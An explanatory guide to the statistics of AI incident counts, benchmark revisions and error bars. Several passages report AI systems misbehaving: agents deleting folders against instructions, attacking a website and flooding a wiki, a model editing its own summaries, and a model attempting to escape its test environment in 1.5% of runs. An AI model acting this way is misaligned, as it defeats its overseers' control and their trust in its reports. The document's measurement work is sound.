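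The researchers' own tests compared daily counts in the first and last months. One, the Mann–Whitney test, pairs every day in one month with every day in the other. The result was 1,017 out of a possible 1,024, meaning that the later day had more incidents in nearly every pair. The researchers also fitted a trend to all 152 days and found growth of about 47% a month. When they adjusted for the growing number of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which is equivalent to growth of about 27% a month.

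That adjusted trend had a p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a Poisson model and 0.006 in a model that allows for clustering. The researchers describe the second result as confirming the first. It is still evidence against zero growth, but far weaker than the first p-value suggests. A factor of 1.80 alone would raise the p-value only to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the second model must have included more clustering or a lower growth estimate.

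### Was July a record?

Most reports of July's figure give only "more than 300". *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an anonymous summary from Daily News, gives an exact count of 306 incidents and a rise of 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June.

| Comparison | Ratio | Poisson interval | Interval widened for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Feb–12 March (319) to 12 Oct–12 Nov (65) | 4.91 | 3.8 to 6.4 | 3.4 to 7.0 |
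| July (306) to June (158) | 1.94 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| July (306) to 9 Feb–12 March (319) | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.12 | 0.78 to 1.18 |

The rise from June to July is far larger than chance would produce. The change from late winter to July is −4%, with an interval from −18% to +12%, or −22% to +18% after allowing for clustering. July could therefore have been moderately better or worse than late winter.

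Part of the 4% drop arises because July has 31 days and the earlier window had 32. The change per day is −1%, with a Poisson interval from −15% to +16%. The 319 incidents in the earlier window were split between February and March, so July may still have had more than any other calendar month, which could explain why it was called a record. Even then, a record count would be weak evidence that the underlying rate had reached a new high.

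The other possible explanation is a change of method. The Observatory could have changed its search terms or its grading model while keeping its definition of an incident. The definition in Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's article, is worded much like the paper's.

InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that the last two months had the highest counts so far, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If those months are June and July, the claim conflicts with the earlier data. February and March together had at least 319 incidents, so one of them had at least 160, more than June's 158. Either the Observatory has changed its method or the two months are July and August, though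 July is the latest month with a published count.

Comparing July only with June probably also misrepresents the trend. Daily News puts the Observatory's total by August at 1,664. If that includes the paper's 698 incidents and stops at the end of July, about 500 happened between 13 March and 31 May. The rate would then have been 10 incidents a day in late winter, 6 in spring, 5 in June and 10 again in July. That looks like a fall followed by a recovery, which the doubling from June to July doesn't show. These rates are tentative because Eastern Eye reports the total of more than 1,600 as the count for 2026 alone, which would make the spring rate higher.

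### Four reasons for a rising count

An interval that excludes no change shows that the recorded rate went up. It doesn't show why, because the count is a product of four things:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share reported × share detected.

The 4.9-fold rise in the count could come from greater use of AI systems, from worse behavior, or from both. Between October and March, developers released a series of models and tools designed to act on their own, including OpenClaw, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. People who had been asking a chatbot questions could now let an agent work on their files, and each hour of that work is another chance for an incident.

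To allow for changes in reporting, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared incidents with the number of posts that passed the first filter. The number of posts rose 1.7-fold and incidents rose 4.9-fold, so incidents per post rose about 2.9-fold. With the wider standard error, the interval is 2.0 to 4.1, so general interest in scheming can't explain the whole rise in incidents.

The benchmark doesn't measure how many people use agents, however. It also can't correct for changes in what people post, such as more users attaching full transcripts good enough to score 5. It may overcorrect, too, because real incidents cause some of the posts in the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a greater tendency to scheme from wider use or changes in reporting.

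In a hypothetical case where the use of agents had doubled and users had become 1.7 times as likely to post about a failure, those two changes would account for a 3.4-fold rise in the count. Failures per use would then have risen by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1. Because that interval extends down to 1.0, or no change, even a very clear rise in the count would provide barely any evidence that the systems had become worse.

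July has a similar problem. That month, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. News of the attack may have made users more alert to odd behaviour or more eager to post about it.

Changes in detection can change a count even faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the serious software vulnerabilities that notable organisations published each month. There were about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, around five times the monthly record before April. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws by itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI then started using their models to search important software. Many of the flaws had probably existed for years. The Poisson interval for 2,500 is only about ± 4%, but it doesn't account for changes in detection, and the increase doesn't mean that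 software became five times less secure.

### From harm to record

Before a harm enters a database, somebody has to notice it, realise that an AI system was involved, and make it public. A collector then has to find the report, accept it as an incident and recognise whether it is new. If half the cases passed each of five such steps, the database would contain 3% of the harms. If 60% passed each step instead, the count would be 2.5 times as large, even if the number of harms stayed the same.

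Each database misses different cases. The Observatory draws only on X, whose users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so it probably misses much of what happens in hospitals or schools. Confidentiality may also prevent professional developers from posting transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but they can't say by how much.

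The human-edited AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it is skewed towards cases that are novel, emotive or fatal. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a folder rarely makes the news. The database had only a small fraction of the incidents the Observatory found.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. A Poisson interval for that count runs from 125 to 174, but it is hard to say what quantity the interval estimates. Atherton, who edits the roundups, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors had researched and processed. The count therefore depends on the editors' workload as well as on events. Some entries also concern earlier periods, so yearly totals can keep changing.

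The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that avoids this bottleneck. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, which caused harm; *hazards*, which could plausibly cause harm; and unrelated stories. A total that combines incidents and hazards therefore includes events that caused no harm.

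The OECD's incident monitor collects articles about an event for four days. It will probably treat later articles as a separate event, so an event that leads to a court case or a slow investigation can be counted several times. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling earlier entries. Until it finishes, a jump in the count at that date may come from the new method. The current volume is also unclear, because one page gives both about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day.

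The OECD's monitor also logged news of the Observatory's record as a single incident, although the record covered more than 300 incidents in the Observatory's own tally. The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, includes a language model's output giving the reason for this classification, which is that the article described actual harms.

Combining databases doesn't remove these biases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that takes incidents from existing databases, classifies them by type of risk and rates the severity of the harm. Severity ratings are useful because a death and a deleted folder shouldn't count equally. But if several databases rely on the same newspapers, a rise in all their counts is not independent confirmation that incidents are increasing.

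### Counts with a denominator

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, such as conversations, agent hours or miles. Dividing a count by exposure gives a rate, which doesn't rise just because use rises. Dividing both ends of the count's interval by the exposure gives the interval for the rate. If the exposures are known exactly, the ratio of two rates has the same standard error on the log scale as the ratio of the two counts.

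Suppose a company's agents caused 20 incidents in 1 million hours last year and 30 in 3 million hours this year. The count rose by half, but the rate fell from 20 to 10 per million hours. The interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.28 to 0.88, so the agents became safer per hour. The Observatory can't make this calculation, because only the developers know how many hours their agents run. A developer could publish that number without revealing anything about individual users.

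The miles driven by self-driving taxis are public, so their crash counts can be converted to rates and compared with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), by a team at the taxi company Waymo, makes this comparison for the miles Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. The human rates are for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was 91% lower (interval 76% to 98%).

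These intervals are far from no change, but they are wide enough to leave the size of the benefit uncertain. The first is consistent with a Waymo rate anywhere from 1% to 13% of the human rate, a 13-fold difference.

Deaths are too rare for a comparison at this mileage. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce an average of about 0.7 deaths, and none about half the time. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a death to exclude the average rate. It has driven many more miles since January 2025, which narrows its intervals for deaths, but they will stay much wider than those for injuries.

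Waymo's employees did the analysis using mileage the company supplied, and the company has an interest in the result. The crashes come from reports that companies must file with the American road safety regulator, so outsiders can at least check the crash count. Reporting bias also affects this comparison, because human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo's cars record everything. Comparing all crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. Injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare because people are more likely to report them.

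## Revisions to early figures

Many published figures change later even though nothing has changed in the world they describe. Such a change is a *revision*. Whether it overturns a conclusion depends on its size and on the reason for it, and there are four common reasons:

| Reason for the revision | What was wrong with the first figure | What to do with the first figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | It was incomplete | Replace it, or correct it for the delay |
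| Corrected error | It was a mistake | Discard it |
| New definition or task set | Nothing, but it measured something else | Compare it only with figures of the same version |
| New analysis | Possibly nothing | Keep both, and treat the gap as extra uncertainty |

A revision often has several of these causes at once. A new study isn't a revision of an earlier one. METR's follow-up with software developers, for example, used newer AI tools and different tasks, so its −18% for the returning developers doesn't replace the +19% from early 2025.

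### 346 incidents, then 362

In January 2026, the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 was 346 incidents. The 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, reported the total as 362. The total for 2024 was 233.

The revision hardly changed the main conclusion. Recorded incidents rose by 48% from 2024 to 2025 using the first total (Poisson interval 26% to 75%) and by 55% using the second (32% to 83%). Both intervals are too narrow because they ignore clusters of incidents and changes in the editors' workload. The revision might have led a reader to conclude that incidents had grown by more than half, but both intervals include 50%, so neither total is enough to establish that.

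Late entries probably explain the extra 16. Atherton reports that the editors added 101 entries between August and October 2025, and that some of the events had surfaced late or had waited to be processed. One was an investment fraud called Quantum AI, which had reportedly been running since around 2020. The first entry in a later roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) is about an AI agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data. The incident is dated 18 March, but the editors added it in May or later.

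The numbers are plausible too. Judging by the entry numbers in another AI Incident Database roundup (2026), the editors added at least 106 entries between February and April 2026. If the AI Index took its count at the end of that period, about 15% of those entries would have to cover incidents from 2025.

But the two totals may also have used different rules. "Incidents in 2025" can mean events that happened in 2025 or entries that the editors created in 2025. The Quantum AI fraud belongs to 2025 under the second rule and probably to 2020 under the first. Researchers could settle this by checking how many entries created after the January count have an incident date in 2025. If there are about 16, late entries explain the gap. Until someone checks, late entries are only a likely explanation.

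### Comparing counts of the same age

Suppose a database usually contains half of a month's incidents one month later and nearly all of them a year later. Anyone who compares last month's count with the count for the same month a year earlier will see a drop of about half, every month, even if the true rate never changes.

The simplest remedy is to compare counts of equal age. An analyst can compare this March's count as of the end of June with last March's count as of the end of June that year. Both counts are incomplete by about the same proportion, so their ratio is roughly right. This requires dated copies of the database, because the live version shows only current totals.

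This problem affects the yearly totals mildly. If the 2024 total of 233 dates from early 2025, late reports had about as much time to arrive as they did for the 2025 total of 362, and the comparison is fair. If the 233 is a recount from 2026, late reports had an extra year to arrive, and the true growth was probably somewhat more than 55%.

Incident counts taken the same length of time after each period ends still aren't comparable if the delay in recording incidents has changed. A database that hires more editors will have more complete counts at each point after a period ends, and that will look like a rise in incidents.

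### Correcting for the delay

An analyst who knows the usual delay can estimate the full count instead of waiting for it. Suppose a database has 80 incidents for the latest quarter, and in the past it has usually had 80% of a quarter's incidents by this age. Then

estimated full count = 80 / 0.8 = 100

standard error = √80 / 0.8 = 11.2

95% interval = 100 ± 1.96 × 11.2 = 78 to 122.

That interval is for the expected count, which is what matters for judging risk. The database's final count is easier to predict, because 80 incidents are already recorded and only the missing 20 or so are uncertain. It will probably be between 90 and 110.

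Suppose the complete count for the same quarter a year earlier is 95. The raw count of 80 is 16% lower, while the corrected count of 100 is 5% higher, with an interval from −22% to +42% for the change. The data therefore don't show whether incidents rose or fell.

The interval around the raw −16% runs from −37% to +13%, so the raw figure would not justify reporting a fall even without the correction. More data narrows the interval but doesn't remove the error caused by reporting delay. With 800 incidents against 950, the raw interval runs from −23% to −7% and excludes no change, although the fall is entirely due to the delay. The corrected figure is still +5%, with an interval from −4% to +16%.

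The 80% is also an estimate. If the share that had arrived by this age varied from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the interval for the full count would widen from 78–122 to about 75–125.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported AI agent incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. As a rough guide, if companies disclosed half of the undisclosed incidents every 70 days, only about 36% of September's incidents would be public by 30 October, the date of the ledger's count. The September count would then need to be multiplied by 2.8 to estimate the total.

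Even that correction is probably too small, because the ledger includes only incidents already disclosed. An incident from August 2026 is included if the company disclosed it within weeks but missing if the company waits until 2027, so recent entries have mostly short delays. The true median delay is probably longer than 70 days. An analyst can reduce this bias by estimating the delay only from incidents old enough for nearly all the disclosures to have arrived.

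### New tasks for old models

METR moved to version 1.1 of its time-horizon suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and left 102 unchanged, which took the total from 170 to 228. METR also switched its evaluation software. The revision partly corrected errors, since METR had generally altered or removed tasks because they were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored.

In March METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which had affected every model to some degree.

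| Model | First 50% horizon (95% interval) | Later 50% horizon (95% interval) | What METR changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) | Tasks and software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) | Tasks and software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At most about 15 h | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) | Curve fitting |

The first value for Claude Opus 4.6 is an upper limit, calculated from METR's statement that the March fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The later values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are from January, so the fix may have lowered them by up to 20% too. A full 20% reduction would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 256 minutes, below its first published value.

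METR's results for OpenAI's o3 show how much the new software and new tasks each contributed to the January revision. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's time horizon from 94 to 78 minutes. The new tasks then raised it to about 120 minutes. On the new tasks, the two sets of software gave almost the same result (116 and 119 minutes). Most of the revision therefore came from the tasks, although some of the difference is noise between runs.

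GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but the new value is well inside the old interval. METR reports that the revised estimates generally fell inside the old intervals. Among the seven models in its table of changes, the only exception is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. Staying inside the old interval is a fairly easy test, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and METR kept many of the old ones.

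The January revision reduced the estimated ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's from 2.1 to 1.5. If the errors are independent, the interval for the ratio narrowed from about 0.5–9 to about 0.5–4. A reader who had described Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as twice as long would have had to retract that claim. On both sets of figures its horizon was probably longer, but the comparison was unresolved because both intervals include 1.

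Comparing GPT-5's first value with Claude Opus 4.5's later one mixes versions and gives a ratio of 2.3, which is larger than the ratio in either version. This mistake is easy to make when one number comes from an old news story and the other from METR's current chart.

### Did the trend survive?

Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite (129 to 211) and every 131 days on the new one (107 to 161), equivalent to growth of about 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. Both suites clearly support the conclusion that horizons were growing several-fold a year, but the estimated rate changed enough that the old doubling time of 165 days lies just outside the new interval.

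The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days because the revision lowered the time horizons of the GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models, which made the trend steeper. The drop is not evidence that progress sped up, since both figures describe roughly the same period. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different things, and both doubling times could be right.

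The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old values in both trends.

The March revision corrected an error. METR had meant to choose the curve that best fitted the results, but its software also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope. The penalty made every curve too flat, which lengthened the estimated horizons of recent models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The old values were wrong, so it makes no sense to average them with the new ones or to treat the gap between them as a range of opinion.

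The mistake was too small to change the overall trend. If the fix lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left the first GPT-4's unchanged, the growth between them would fall from 91-fold to 73-fold, and the doubling time based on those two models alone would rise from 4.9 months to 5.2. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was between 2.2 and 2.8 times Claude Opus 4.5's both before and after the fix.

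METR's alternative analyses use the same data as its published horizons and don't correct a clear mistake. Capping every task's length at 8 hours, for instance, lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. If METR adopted one of these analyses, its published horizons would change, but a reader who had already allowed for the choice of method would learn little.

### Faulty questions

A benchmark's questions can be wrong too. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

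Errors like these do most damage to high scores. Suppose a share *e* of the questions have answer keys that reject every correct answer. A model that can really solve a share *p* of all the questions, faulty ones included, then scores

p × (1 − e).

If *e* is 10%, a model that can solve 5% of the questions scores 0.5 percentage points lower, and a model that can solve 95% scores 9.5 points lower.

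When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In the worst case, Tier 4 had the same 42% share of faulty problems as the rest of FrontierMath, and every fault made a correct answer impossible. Even then, the true figure would have been about 9% (5 / 0.58), so it was safe to conclude that models could solve very few of these problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. If the worst-case faults had remained, no model could have scored above 58% by solving problems correctly, and readers might have mistaken this ceiling for a limit on AI capability.

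OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark of 500 tasks. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the tasks that models fail are the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%.

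An audit of failures can also find good solutions that a test rejected, but not bad solutions that it accepted, because those are recorded as passes. The 138 tasks OpenAI audited were mostly failures. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This exposure raises scores while unfair tests lower them, so the audit alone can't show whether a particular model's score is too high or too low.

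Unfair tests distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. If one model solves 20 more of 500 tasks than another, it leads by 4 points. If the tests for 82 of the tasks reject every solution, neither model solved any of those 82, and removing them raises the lead to 4.8 points (20/418). The standard error rises in almost the same proportion, so the p-value barely changes. Leaked problems are a greater threat to comparisons, because one developer's training data may contain more of them than another's.

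### From dozens to tens of thousands

In late September 2026, the reported number of incidents involving AI agents seemed to rise a thousandfold in two days because the earlier and later figures were counts of different things. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) contrasted a new figure with the "dozens" that OpenAI had mentioned shortly before.

*OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its models might have affected. This figure counts organisations, each of which could have received anywhere from one agent visit to thousands. OpenAI said in a statement that a notification doesn't mean there was a security incident (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with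 US government websites*).

Mills (2026) reported the larger figure in *Scoop* on 26 September. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure covers at least two companies instead of one. It includes both internal tests and real use, and both failed and successful attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

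Other totals from the same month use different units. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, one of the six covered 27 instances of a model editing its own summaries, and OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes what OpenAI calls "the wiki incident", about 17,000 posts on a disused German website. That adds 1 to a count of incidents or about 17,000 to a count of posts.

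Dividing one of these numbers by another doesn't give a growth rate. Nor does a count in the tens of thousands establish that the models misbehave often, because the total number of tests isn't known precisely. Mills reports that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. She also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Most tests aren't designed to elicit escape attempts, so the rate across all tests could be much lower.

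Marcus is right that the new figure matters, because it shows that the published reports had covered only a small part of what the companies were looking into. His question about the episodes that did cause harm is also a good one, since a small share of tens of thousands could still be hundreds or thousands. But "the toll has risen" suggests that more incidents happened, which the evidence doesn't show. Mills's sources expected the total to grow further as investigators worked through the records, and that growth would come from counting past incidents late.

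When a definition changes, the best remedy is to apply the new one to the earlier period. METR did this when it retested older models on its new tasks. OpenAI could do the same by publishing monthly counts of each type of episode its agents produced, under one definition, along with the number of runs. Otherwise, the new figure starts a new series that isn't directly comparable with the old one.

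### Why striking results tend to shrink

Figures that attract attention because they are large often come down later, even when nobody made a mistake. An estimate can be large because the true effect is large or because sampling error pushed it up. Selecting the largest estimates therefore also selects upward errors, which are unlikely to recur when the measurement is repeated.

Suppose developers try many small changes to a model. The true gains average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each test has a standard error of 3 points. If both follow bell curves, the best guess at the true gain is

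estimate × 2² / (2² + 3²) = estimate × 0.31.

A reported gain of 8 points therefore suggests a true gain of about 2.5 points. About 5% of the changes would show a statistically significant gain, and those gains would average 7.4 points. If the developers retested the changes that showed significant gains, the new estimates would average 2.3 points.

Gains measured on larger tests shrink less when retested. With a standard error of 1 point instead of 3, the statistically significant gains would average 3.2 points and their retests 2.6. A surprising result from a small study should therefore be discounted more than the same result from a large one.

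The discount corrects for selection, so it shouldn't be applied to every early figure. If a developer commits to publishing a result before seeing it, a repeat is as likely to be higher as lower. The figures for all five 2025 models in METR's table of changes went up in January, because the new tasks had a larger effect than any tendency for early figures to shrink. Incident counts for recent months also usually go up as late reports come in. Late reports and selection can both affect a month that makes the news for its record count. Its total may still rise, while the next month's is likely to be lower even if the underlying rate stays the same.

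### Using past revisions to widen today's interval

If a publisher has revised its figures many times, those revisions show how far the latest figure might move. Suppose a database has published first and final counts for six earlier quarters, and the final counts were 5, 12, 8, 20, 10 and 5% higher than the first. The average revision is +10%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The first count for the new quarter is 200.

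1. Shift the estimate by the average revision: 200 × 1.10 = 220.
2. Scale the sampling error in the same way: √200 × 1.10 = 15.6.
3. Calculate the error from the revision itself: 200 × 0.056 = 11.2.
4. Combine the two: √(15.6² + 11.2²) = 19.2.

The interval is 220 ± 1.96 × 19.2, or 182 to 258. The ordinary Poisson interval for the first count would have been 172 to 228. Most of the improvement comes from the shift, because revisions that nearly always go the same way are a bias that a wider interval alone won't remove. (Six revisions give only a rough idea of the spread, so a cautious analyst would widen the interval a little more.)

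Analysts should add only errors that the published interval leaves out. METR's intervals already allow for the choice of tasks, and six of the seven revised horizons in its table fell inside the old intervals, so adding the January revisions would count the same uncertainty twice. The intervals do not allow for mistakes in the curve fitting. If another such mistake typically changed a horizon by about 20%, it would add an error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. GPT-5's standard error would rise from 0.36 to √(0.36² + 0.2²), or 0.41, and its interval would be about 14% wider on that scale.

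The method assumes that future revisions will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for late reports, which arrive in much the same way every quarter, but less so for coding mistakes. The method doesn't work for changes of definition. A sensible interval around the number of organisations that OpenAI had notified would not have reached tens of thousands, and didn't need to, because the number of organisations hadn't changed.

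## What a report of a score or a count should state

Readers can correct a count for late entries, or compare two models properly, only if the publisher gives the necessary details. Publishers often omit these details, and many give no error band.

### Current practice

*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review, covered 445 papers on AI benchmarks. Only 16% of them ran any statistical tests, according to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. The share with error bars could be higher, because a paper can report an interval without running a test. In his research paper, Arawjo describes the same 16% more broadly, as the share that report "any statistics". The figure is safer to treat as a rough sign that most benchmark papers neglect uncertainty.

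Software is part of the problem. Arawjo found that almost none of the tools for small evaluations quantify uncertainty. Two industry products, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, did not, and he admits that his own earlier tool draws bar charts without error bars. A contributor to *Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly ask* (2025), a discussion on Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests another reason, the lack of a formal model of error in many machine-learning methods. That may explain why a neural network's predictions come without intervals, but a benchmark score is usually an average, and its standard error can be calculated with a textbook formula.

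When developers and leaderboards do print error bars, they often don't explain them. Arawjo gives these examples, which are ones he came across and not a systematic survey:

| Publisher | How it labels its error bars |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (a mathematics system) | Standard errors |
| Scale AI | "±" with no explanation, or "range" |
| Anthropic | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
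| Epoch AI | Standard errors, but only in two views of the data |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals |

Anthropic's label omits whether the bar is a standard error or an interval. Sampling "within problems" presumably means redrawing the attempts at each problem while keeping the problems fixed. If so, the bars cover only run-to-run variation and apply only to those problems, which most readers would not infer from the label. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, intervals of that kind were a few times narrower than intervals that allowed for the choice of tasks.

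*System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, have similar gaps. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes one accuracy score as "slightly below Mythos 5 (within error bars)". This could mean that the difference is smaller than one standard error, or only that two 95% intervals overlap, which can happen even when the difference is statistically significant.

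*Section 6*, a third-party digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores averaged over five trials but no confidence intervals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Mythos Preview scored 94.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, Mythos Preview's score has a margin of error of up to ±3.2 points, so its 0.2-point lead is too small to support any conclusion.

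Corrections to two other cards show why a report should state settings accurately. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and six days later changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 did best on a business simulation from "max" to "high". Anyone who had tried to reproduce either result from the first version would have used the wrong settings. Anthropic deserves credit for dating and listing the corrections rather than making them silently.

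### One standard error or a 95% interval

In 2024 Anthropic encouraged researchers to give the standard error next to every score, because a reader can then calculate a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If two scores are independent, a reader can also combine their standard errors to get the standard error of the difference between them.

Reporting a standard error also requires fewer assumptions than reporting a confidence interval. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reprints a conference checklist for machine-learning papers that accepts bars of one standard error if the paper identifies them as such. If the authors haven't verified that the errors follow a bell curve, the checklist prefers a bar labelled "2-sigma" to one labelled as a 96% confidence interval. The "2-sigma" label describes how they calculated the bar without implying a coverage rate that may be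 wrong.

The main argument for 95% intervals is that readers misread shorter error bars. Arawjo argues that a bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time, yet readers treat it as nearly certain. Suppose two models score 70% and 75%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Bars of one standard error run from 68 to 72 and from 73 to 77, so the second model looks clearly better. The 95% bars overlap, running from 66 to 74 and from 71 to 79. If the scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +10.5 points, which includes zero, so the shorter bars would have misled the reader.

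Intervals also work better than a single "±" number for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100%, because a good interval is lopsided there and "±" can't show that. The conference checklist warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

Anthropic's advice was about the number printed beside a score, so it conflicts little with Arawjo's view. He agrees that evaluators should report standard errors too, but objects to drawing them as bars. A sensible compromise is to put the standard error in the table and the 95% interval on the chart, both labeled.

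No choice of bar makes comparison by eye reliable, though. The table shows the p-value for the difference between two equally precise scores whose bars just touch:

| Length of bar on each side | Coverage | p-value, independent scores | p-value, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 68% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1.39 standard errors | 83% | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 1.64 standard errors | 90% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
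| 1.96 standard errors | 95% | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

If two scores are independent, error bars showing 83% confidence intervals will just touch when the difference between the scores reaches the usual 5% significance threshold. But models on the same benchmark usually answer the same questions, and Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores. At a correlation of 0.5, bars of one standard error give about the right answer, and 95% bars are far too wide. The right length depends on a correlation that readers can't see, so a chart that readers will use to compare scores should include the interval for the difference.

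### Displays without a hard edge

A value just outside a 95% interval is almost as compatible with the data as one just inside it. In a 2014 paper, Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher argued that when the interval is drawn as an error bar, readers nevertheless see a sharp drop in likelihood at the end of the bar. They also wrote that when the error bar sits on top of a solid column, readers think values inside the column are likelier than values equally far above its top.

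Correll and Gleicher's experiments found that people drew more accurate conclusions from *gradient plots*, which show the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out at both ends. Violin plots, which are wider where a value is more probable, did about as well. The original gradient assumed errors close to a bell curve, so Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that works with any interval method. The block is solid within the 95% limits and fades to 20% opacity at the 99% limits and 2% at the 99.9% limits. For a model with 70 right answers out of 100, the block would be solid from 61 to 79, with the 99% limits at 58 and 82 and the 99.9% limits at 55 and 85.

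The solid block still gives 62% the same weight as 70%, although 70% fits the data much better. A plot by the UK AI Security Institute avoids this by drawing the whole probability distribution for each score, with a dot at the average and lines for the 95% credible interval. It also shows conventional standard-error bars alongside for comparison. This display takes more space and requires a prior. To compare two models, a single gradient of the difference, with a line at zero, would probably help more than two gradients side by side.

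### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of test items. The draft also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as the total.

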